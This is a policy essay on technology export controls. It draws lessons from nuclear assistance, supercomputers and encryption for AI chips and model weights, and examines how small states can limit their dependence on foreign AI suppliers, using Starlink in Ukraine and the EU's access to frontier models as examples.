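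Both estimates rest on very few cases. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The margin of error on the eightfold figure runs from about two times to 28 times. Suppliers also choose whom to help, so the recipients may have been more likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig compared recipients with similar states that got no help and found an even larger effect, but such comparisons can't fully account for how determined a government was. In his results, a state's own industry mattered more than foreign help. States above a certain level of steel and electricity production had about 30 times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons as those below it.

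Israel's program shows how much a supplier can do. In 1958 it had little more than a small research reactor. France then built a large reactor and a plutonium plant and trained Israeli scientists, and Israel had its first weapon by 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for help from the 1960s on, and both refused. Egypt never got the bomb, but refusal can't be the whole explanation, because Kroenig's own list shows that France gave Egypt sensitive nuclear help in 1980.

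Equipment and designs are often not enough. Kroenig cites Alexander Montgomery's argument that recipients still struggle without tacit knowledge, the skills people acquire only by doing the work. Montgomery later argued in a 2013 chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, that assistance can even slow a program down. That could happen if engineers spend years on imported equipment they don't understand.

Pakistan and Libya are the only recipients on Kroenig's list that got help with plutonium, uranium enrichment and weapon design. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was working, and Pakistan probably had a weapon by 1990. Libya never built one, though it had only a few years to try before giving up its program.

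Libya's supplier was the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist. Khan had worked in the Dutch enrichment industry in the 1970s and taken home designs for gas centrifuges, which are spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, trace the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Western governments had tried to keep Pakistan from getting the bomb, but it became a supplier that they didn't control. Still, the network's effect is easy to overstate, because North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, which doesn't come from centrifuges.

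Most nuclear trade is civilian, but Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. He also counted more than 2,000 civilian agreements between 1950 and 2000, so the typical agreement did not lead to a bomb. A government that already wants nuclear weapons also has a reason to seek civilian help, which can make the help look more dangerous than it is.

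Critics add that civilian nuclear programs can restrain a state from building nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that these programs increase a state's technical ability but also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. *Supply to Deny* objects that studies like Fuhrmann's draw attention away from the ways nuclear supply has supported nonproliferation. For example, a supplier can demand inspections in return for a reactor.

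Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that supply controls still have much effect. He argues that nearly any state could now build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers can control. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports his count of 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. He found that access to technology was no longer the main constraint by the 1970s and 1980s, because countries' own engineering had improved while the centrifuge stayed the same. MIT News reported that, in his view, today's policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs.

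Iraq's experience is evidence against a strong version of this argument. Between 1981 and 1991 it tried centrifuges and several other methods, spending billions of dollars without getting a weapon. Supply controls probably still delay a state with weak industry by many years, while a capable industrial state can do without a supplier. If Kemp is right, most industrial states lack nuclear weapons because they have chosen not to build them.

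### Supercomputers and the controllability test

Until the mid-1980s, the United States required approval to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. It coordinated its policy with allies through a committee called CoCom, founded in 1949. The Soviet bloc built its own computers, but they were much worse, and nearly all the fastest machines came from American firms. When Japanese firms began to compete in the early 1980s, the United States persuaded Japan to join it in a 1984 agreement on supercomputer exports.

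*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, judged that the Cold War export controls had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected, with few known cases of a target secretly acquiring and using a powerful Western computer. However, successful smugglers leave little evidence. The Soviet Union also built a huge nuclear arsenal without American supercomputers. The controls probably made its military research slower and more expensive but did not prevent it.

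Personal computers made the old policy unworkable because manufacturers around the world sold them by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed models such as the IBM PC-XT from control. The government concentrated on machines above a performance threshold, which from the early 1990s it measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS was a forerunner of total processing performance (TPP), the measure that American rules now use for AI chips.

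Goodman and colleagues proposed a test for whether such a threshold makes sense. First they estimated a lower bound, the most powerful computer that governments can't keep from a target. A computer is hard to control if it is small, made by many firms and sold by many dealers, or if the target can build one equally fast. Then they estimated an upper bound, the computing power that important military uses require. A control makes sense only if the lower bound is below the upper bound, because otherwise the target can meet its military needs with computers that governments can't keep from it.

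In mid-1995, supercomputer export controls could still restrict some military uses. Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound, below which controls could not work, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military uses, mainly research and development, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. But the researchers expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. If so, the least demanding uses in the first group would be beyond control within about two years, and those in the second by the end of the decade. Software improvements also tend to reduce the computing power needed for a given task, which narrowed the gap further.

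The government kept raising the threshold. The table is based on McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). The first two figures are general definitions of a supercomputer, and the rest are the levels above which civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

| Date of announcement or rule | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
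| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling every year on average. Officials knew much more about which computers were on the market than about what foreign militaries could do with them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that nuclear weapons were the only application for which the government had identified the performance levels countries of concern might use. A second Stanford study the same year, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It had become hard to find a use that was vital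 to national security, within a target country's abilities, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

Even the higher thresholds could not control clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share a job over a network. By 1999, people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold set in August 2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the control system ineffective because it applied to single machines. A research centre in India, one of the countries subject to the threshold, already had a cluster. By 2004 a new desktop computer typically reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so 16 to 32 of them would nominally match the 190,000 threshold.

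Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without commercial software the operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The controls could therefore still delay a less skilled user, even when they couldn't deny it the computing power.

Some restricted machines also reached weapons laboratories. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and in 1997 a Sun computer ended up at a Chinese military research institute. China sent its machine back the same year, and after two years of negotiations Russia agreed to move its computers to a commercial centre. The US government had more success with these computers than with the Stinger missiles in Afghanistan, partly because it was dealing with governments and knew where the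 machines were.

The supercomputer controls never formally ended. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group that had replaced CoCom, adopted a new way to measure computing power. The United States has since shifted its focus to AI chips.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the work of guessing it. After the Second World War, armed forces and governments were almost the only users of encryption, so the United States treated it as a munition and required exporters to get a separate licence for each sale. The controls were mainly meant to keep foreign communications readable by American intelligence agencies.

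Export controls on encryption became harder to justify when banks and shops began to need it too. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) points out that a system good enough to protect a billion-dollar transfer looks the same as one good enough for a top-secret message. In 1992 the American government agreed to quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. An ordinary personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed about 5,500 years to break a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own standard.

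The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than export rules allowed. Copies spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year but brought no charges. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government didn't challenge the book. Doing so would have meant arguing in court that printed text lacked free-speech protection.

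Foreign companies also supplied strong encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. It rated foreign and American products about equal in quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group, paid for part of the survey. But the German company Brokat had clearly benefited from the American rules. It entered online banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and came to hold half the European market.

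The government also tried to make encryption it could read. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, a system with 80-bit keys and built-in access for federal agencies, but few people adopted it. From late 1996 it let companies export 56-bit products more easily if they promised to develop a way to recover customers' keys. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998, when many customers already wanted 128-bit keys.

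By 1999, a bill to loosen the controls had passed five House committees, and in September the Clinton administration agreed to loosen them. Its new rules, issued on January 14, 2000, let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, though not to countries on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Sales to foreign governments remained more restricted. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created huge demand for encryption, and to open-source software, which programmers around the world wrote together and shared freely. The government also wanted secure commercial products for its own use.

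Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Their judgment is more convincing because both then worked for Sun Microsystems, which had an interest in looser rules. But in its later years the policy largely affected Americans. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of a product, so customers at home also got weak encryption or none. A criminal or foreign agent who cared enough could use the encryption program PGP. In the 1990s the controls therefore mostly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their computer.

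### The three cases compared

| Question | Nuclear technology | Supercomputers | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did governments control? | Materials, equipment, designs and expert help | Single machines above a performance threshold | Devices and software, mainly by key length |
| Could the target make it alone? | Industrial states could, but weaker ones often failed | Not at first, but later it could link ordinary computers | Yes, with a few skilled programmers |
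| Who else would supply it? | A few states, including France, China and Pakistan | Mainly Japan, which joined the controls | Firms in 35 countries by 1999, and anyone with a copy of PGP |
| How did the control end? | It continues | Thresholds rose as ordinary computers improved | The United States gave up most of it in 2000 |

The second and third questions seem to matter most. The supercomputer controls worked while the target's own machines were poor and the only other major supplier cooperated. The encryption controls met neither condition once encryption became ordinary software. The nuclear controls have lasted longest, but treaties, alliances and the states' own choices have supported them, so they are weak evidence that restricting supply is enough.

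### How closely AI resembles these cases

AI chips most resemble supercomputers and nuclear equipment, since they are physical goods with few makers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Several of those companies are in places that cooperate closely with the United States, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Judged by the number of manufacturers, chips should be easier to control than centrifuge parts.

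Whether AI chips pass Goodman and colleagues' proposed test depends on how the chips are used. Limiting chips can keep a small group from training a frontier model, but not from running GLM-5.2 on one rented server, so it can't prevent harms that GLM-5.2 already makes possible.

The American chip rule of November 2026 avoids the mistake GAO criticised, because it counts linked chips together. Developers could still get around it if they learned to train one model across many separate sites, and Belfield acknowledges that such advances would weaken the case for controlling compute. Better software is a more immediate problem, because it lets developers train better models every year under the same threshold.

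Downloadable model weights most resemble the encryption software PGP, because anyone can copy them. Their leading publishers are also outside the United States. Japan agreed to restrict its supercomputers because it was an ally, whereas China is America's main rival in AI and has its own reasons for deciding which models its firms may release.

Weights differ from encryption software in two important ways. First, one programmer could write PGP, but a strong open-weight model takes a company with a large budget, so a government has only a few publishers to deal with before a release. Second, foreign encryption could completely replace American encryption, because a message that nobody can break needs no further protection. An open-weight model some months behind the frontier can replace the best hosted model for many jobs, but not the most demanding ones.

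An American ban on publishing model weights might also be challenged on free-speech grounds, as encryption controls were. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish encryption code online without a licence and won in two federal courts. The appeals court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case, and the government then used its new rules to have the case declared moot. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether such code is protected speech, and the legal status of model weights is at least as uncertain.

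Hosted models have no close match in the three cases, because the supplier hands over only the model's answers. Solicitors Journal gives this as one reason AI controls might do better than the encryption controls did. The nearest precedents are the conditions the United States attached to some supercomputer exports, such as round-the-clock surveillance, software that recorded how the machine was used, and limits on who could use it. These conditions were hard to enforce abroad. China refused to allow checks on delivered computers until 1998, and in January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

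The host of an AI model has much more control over it than any exporter had over a computer in Beijing, although people can still get around that control through distillation or rival hosts.

All three controls were aimed mainly at states, which can also be persuaded not to seek a technology. Kemp concludes that if governments can no longer withhold nuclear technology, they may have to address the motives for wanting it. Some evidence suggests this can work. In most of Kroenig's results, states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to acquire their own nuclear weapons. A security guarantee is of no use to an extortion gang, so once the gang can download a capable model, governments have to rely on better defences and the threat of arrest.

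## What can small states do about depending on foreign suppliers?

A small state can't end its dependence on foreign AI suppliers, because even a country that builds its own data centers has to import the chips. But it can make a cut-off much less damaging, most cheaply by keeping a downloaded model ready on hardware it controls.

### How access becomes influence

A supplier can use a customer's fear of losing a service to win concessions. Suppose a ministry gets $100 million worth of benefit a year from a hosted model, and its best substitute would give it $20 million. Losing the model would cost it $80 million a year, so it should accept any demand that costs less than that. If the ministry prepares a substitute worth $70 million, the limit falls to $30 million, even if it never uses the substitute. Cutting off the ministry would also hurt the supplier, which would lose the ministry's fees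 and perhaps the business of other customers who worry that they will be next.

Suppliers can also attach conditions. The American company SpaceX said in February 2023 that it was restricting Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet service to control drones. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry asked for American permission and more than $1 billion to use Starlink over Russia. Business Standard noted in July 2026 that organisations with access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, had to accept far stricter terms than ordinary customers.

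A third source of influence is what the supplier learns about the customer. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, one open question in the EU's negotiations for access to Mythos was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while the model was in use. A model that searches a government's network for flaws produces a list of the network's weak points, and few governments would want that list left on foreign servers.

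Cutting off a customer tends to weaken a supplier's threat to do it again, because every customer who sees it has a reason to look elsewhere. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* says that other countries repeatedly denied India critical technologies after its 1974 nuclear test, and that each refusal eventually pushed India to develop its own. But India had a large scientific establishment to draw on, and a country without one may be unable to do the same even if it sees the need.

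### Services withdrawn in wartime

In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, days after President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarreled publicly at the White House. American officials confirmed the suspension on March 5. Two days later, the satellite company Maxar said the US government had also suspended Ukraine's access to a federal program that distributes commercial satellite images. The United States agreed to resume intelligence sharing on March 11, when Ukraine accepted a US-proposed 30-day ceasefire, and access to the images returned soon after.

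It is hard to tell how much the suspension affected the fighting. Within about ten days, Russian forces retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, but they had already been threatening its supply road for weeks. The political effect looks clearer, since Ukraine accepted the proposal six days after the suspension became public. But Washington had paused arms deliveries too, so intelligence was only part of the pressure.

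Restrictions on Starlink have affected both Ukraine and Russia. Russia couldn't buy the service legally, but its forces got terminals through middlemen and activated accounts in the names of front people in third countries, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). They used some terminals to guide drones far behind the front. After one such drone reportedly hit a passenger train on January 27, 2026, killing six people, Ukraine worked with SpaceX to block terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres per hour. In early February, Ukraine and SpaceX disconnected every terminal that Ukraine had not verified. Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week.

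Russia responded by laying cables and using short-range wireless links and other satellites. By March, Ukrainian troops estimated that Russia had recovered about 60 percent of its earlier coordination, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia's battlefield coordination collapses without Starlink, then Ukraine seizes a rare opening*. That figure is an opponent's guess. Russia also continued its offensive and its mass drone and missile attacks, according to blue News' *Musk and Ukraine cut off the Russians' network*.

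In October, Ukraine also faced speed limits on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX provides mainly under Pentagon contracts. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that drones began losing their connections above 160 km/h on October 14. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day, then rose again. On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment were 71 percent below the previous month's average, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). One day's count is a small sample, but drone crews also described serious problems, and one commander said his unit had lost more than $1 million worth of drones in a night.

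Normal speeds returned on October 24. On November 12, Zelensky said that a limit of 161 kilometres per hour was back along the entire front and that interceptors could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Reuters' *Zelensky says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*. SpaceX said that nothing had changed.

A customer in Ukraine's position can't be sure whom to bargain with, because nobody has accepted responsibility for the October limits. *Ukraine says Starlink back to normal after week of throttling* (2026), a Reuters story, says the order came from inside the White House, while CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* says SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, was responsible for the disruption. Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides its limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield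 Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). Trump denies making the decision.

The October limits began while Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. If the limits were meant to stop the attacks, they failed, because Ukraine was still attacking refineries in November. They also show that a supplier can apply pressure by making a service worse without ending it. An AI company could do much the same by sending one country's requests to an older model.

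Ukraine's use of Starlink kept growing after March 2025, even though it had good reason to reduce its dependence. It had an estimated 160,000 terminals in early 2025 and about 200,000 by that autumn, and a supplier said in October 2026 that tens of thousands more were arriving every month. Kuragina says an independent satellite network would take years to build, and considers a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones the most realistic alternative; drones that can steer themselves don't need a connection that a supplier could cut.

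### Europe's response to American limits on AI

European governments have tried to build their own capacity and have negotiated for access to American models. The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on June 3, 2026, nine days before the US order that briefly took Anthropic's newest models offline. Europe relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services and infrastructure. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members steering the act through the European Parliament, warned that "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

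The act is meant to triple Europe's data center capacity in five to seven years, which would cost about €200 billion, mostly from private investors. It sets out four levels of protection for cloud services used by public bodies, according to RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*. The first covers where providers keep data, and the second adds audits and safeguards against foreign control. The third excludes foreign control and sets requirements for EU staff, and the fourth requires full European development and control. Each government would decide which level its work needs. The Parliament's draft report of November would extend the system to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

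The act is not yet law, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members, reports that some companies and groups, most of them non-European, consider it discriminatory. The act would also leave the EU heavily dependent on foreign chips, since even a data center with European owners and staff would still need new ones from Nvidia. The EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's chips and gets almost all of its most advanced ones from the United States and Asia, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026).

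In July the Commission also invited bids to build "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centers, and hopes to raise €20 billion for them. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for a little over half a gigawatt, less than a third of what OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the headline sums are targets for money the Commission hopes to attract. They include €120 billion for chips and only €2 billion over seven years for open-source software.

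The EU's talks on Mythos were slow. In April, Britain's AISI had already tested the model, but of eight national cyber agencies in Europe, only Germany's told Politico it was in talks with Anthropic. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The American order complicated the negotiations over terms, which took months. ENISA had Mythos 5 by September 10, but not the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA's three-month wait was not much shorter than the time open-weight models usually take to catch up with the leading models on general tests.

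ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A second supplier helps if one company refuses access or its service fails, but much less against the US government, which can restrict both.

### Britain, the Gulf and the regional models

Britain got early access to Mythos partly because AISI had something to offer. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* credits the institute's £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff and good relations with developers. The funding is small compared with the cost of a large data center. But the advantage had limits. Bloomberg reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

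A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced plans for what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The model is unlikely to reach the frontier, because OpenAI's compute budget is far larger than those of followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai. A British budget could pay for a good model that trails the frontier, which might be enough for a defence ministry that mainly wants a model nobody else can switch off. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) compares the country's position to its existing reliance on American technical support for its Trident nuclear missiles.

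Gulf states have the money to buy compute on a large scale. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI estimates would cost about $190 billion. That November the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. Each allocation has roughly the computing power of 80,000 H100s. The US government can't easily take back delivered chips, but it can refuse to license the next shipment, and chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear.

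Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, has asked for trusted partners to have a say in American controls, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Joining an American-led group has not yet given governments that influence. In June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US partnership covering AI, chips and critical minerals, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. Membership may help with supplies of chips and minerals, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access to models when it sees fit.

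Poorer countries have mostly adapted existing models or worked together. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026, and the project is linked to the region's first supercomputing centre. SEA-LION serves Southeast Asia, and Singapore's national program has built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Such projects serve neglected languages and give local engineers practice, which builds absorptive capacity. They are only partly independent, because a project built on Qwen can keep the version it has but needs Alibaba to release the next one.

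Chinese companies also sell complete AI packages. RUSI notes that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Huawei also makes its own AI chips, so a buyer could avoid American suppliers altogether. But in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using those chips could break American export rules. A buyer would also be replacing one powerful supplier with another. China's draft export controls would give its government power over the release of the largest new models, much as Washington has power over the release of Anthropic's.

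### What each option costs and secures

| Option | Cost | What it secures | What a supplier could still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chips and data centers | About $240,000 for the eight H100s in one server, and $38 billion for a one-gigawatt center | Private use of any model the state already has | New chips, spare parts and software updates |
| Open weights | Nothing to download GLM-5.2, then about $210,000 a year to rent a server for it | A permanent copy that works offline | Later versions, and the server if it is rented |
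| Several suppliers | Extra contracts, testing and staff training | Service when one company fails or refuses | All American models at once, if Washington orders it |
| Pooled purchase | Years of negotiation and some loss of national choice | Better prices, notice periods and contract terms | The whole service, but at the cost of a much larger customer |
| Guaranteed-access treaty | Concessions to the supplier's government, such as inspections | A legal claim and a procedure for disputes | The whole service, if the government breaks the treaty or cites national security |

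The first two options work best together. A downloaded model is of little use in a country with nowhere to run it. Gomes cites research that calls places "compute deserts" if their public clouds offer no AI chips. A state that rents a server abroad to run its downloaded model is protected against the model's developer but not against the cloud company. Gomes adds that cheap use of a finished model doesn't give a country the ability to train one or adapt it to its own laws and language.

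Pooling gives small states some of the bargaining power they lack alone. The EU proposal would let the Commission negotiate contracts for several member states, and a supplier would be more reluctant to cut off 27 countries than one. But members don't always want the same thing. An earlier EU plan to certify cloud services stalled over sovereignty requirements. In December 2025 France's domestic intelligence agency extended its contract with the American firm Palantir, although the French government was promoting European alternatives. Countries that share a data center also depend on the country that hosts it.

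A treaty would cost less than a data center, but it protects a small state only if the supplier's government honors it. Trade agreements usually contain exceptions for national security, the reason Washington gave for its June order. A stronger kind of guarantee exists for nuclear fuel. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, funded by about $150 million from donors, for member states that can't get fuel on the ordinary market. A similar arrangement for AI could keep a copy of a model's weights, and servers to run it, in a neutral country. Developers would probably resist, because each additional copy could be stolen.

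Gomes proposes an international body that would have some of the nuclear agency's functions and rely partly on safeguards built into chips. Suppliers might accept this arrangement to keep their customers. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* cites Anthropic's figure that 80 percent of its consumer use is outside the United States, and argues that America shouldn't give other countries a reason to side with China.

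### Is spending on sovereignty wasteful?

One argument against self-sufficiency is cost. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control* says that competing at the frontier is too expensive even for India, and that openly available models can handle ordinary business tasks. A small state that trained a national model from scratch might find a better one free to download a few months later. RUSI warns that protected local companies may also become uncompetitive. A ministry that has to avoid the best foreign services may be easier to hack, because a single flaw that the attacker's newer model finds and the defender's older one misses can be enough for a breach.

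The disruption of June 2026 was also mild, since it lasted less than three weeks and older models kept working. In 19 days without its usual model, the ministry in the earlier example would have lost about $4.2 million with a substitute worth $20 million a year, or about $1.6 million with one worth $70 million. If such an outage happened every year, the better substitute would save $2.6 million a year, which is enough to rent about 12 servers that can run GLM-5.2 but far less than a research budget like MiniMax's.

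Supporters of sovereignty spending can reply that states should insure against long cut-offs rather than brief outages. Ukraine's experience suggests that a supplier is most likely to cut or limit a service during a dispute, when the customer needs it most. If a cut-off lasted a year, the better substitute would save the ministry $50 million. Having that substitute would also reduce what the supplier could demand before any cut-off. Some capacity at home can also make a supplier more willing to share. The United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons program after the Second World War and resumed cooperation in the 1950s, once Britain had developed its own technology.

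A small state can justify some kinds of spending much better than others. A stored open-weight model, enough servers for essential work and staff who can use them would protect it during a long dispute, at a price most governments can afford. Britain's nuclear example is less helpful to a state that can't realistically match its supplier, though AISI shows that skilled testers can earn some access without a national model. Mint proposes that India pursue a similarly limited goal of ensuring that decisions made abroad can't disable AI in healthcare, education, government and defence. A hospital system could test whether it meets that standard by disconnecting its foreign models for a day and working with the substitute.
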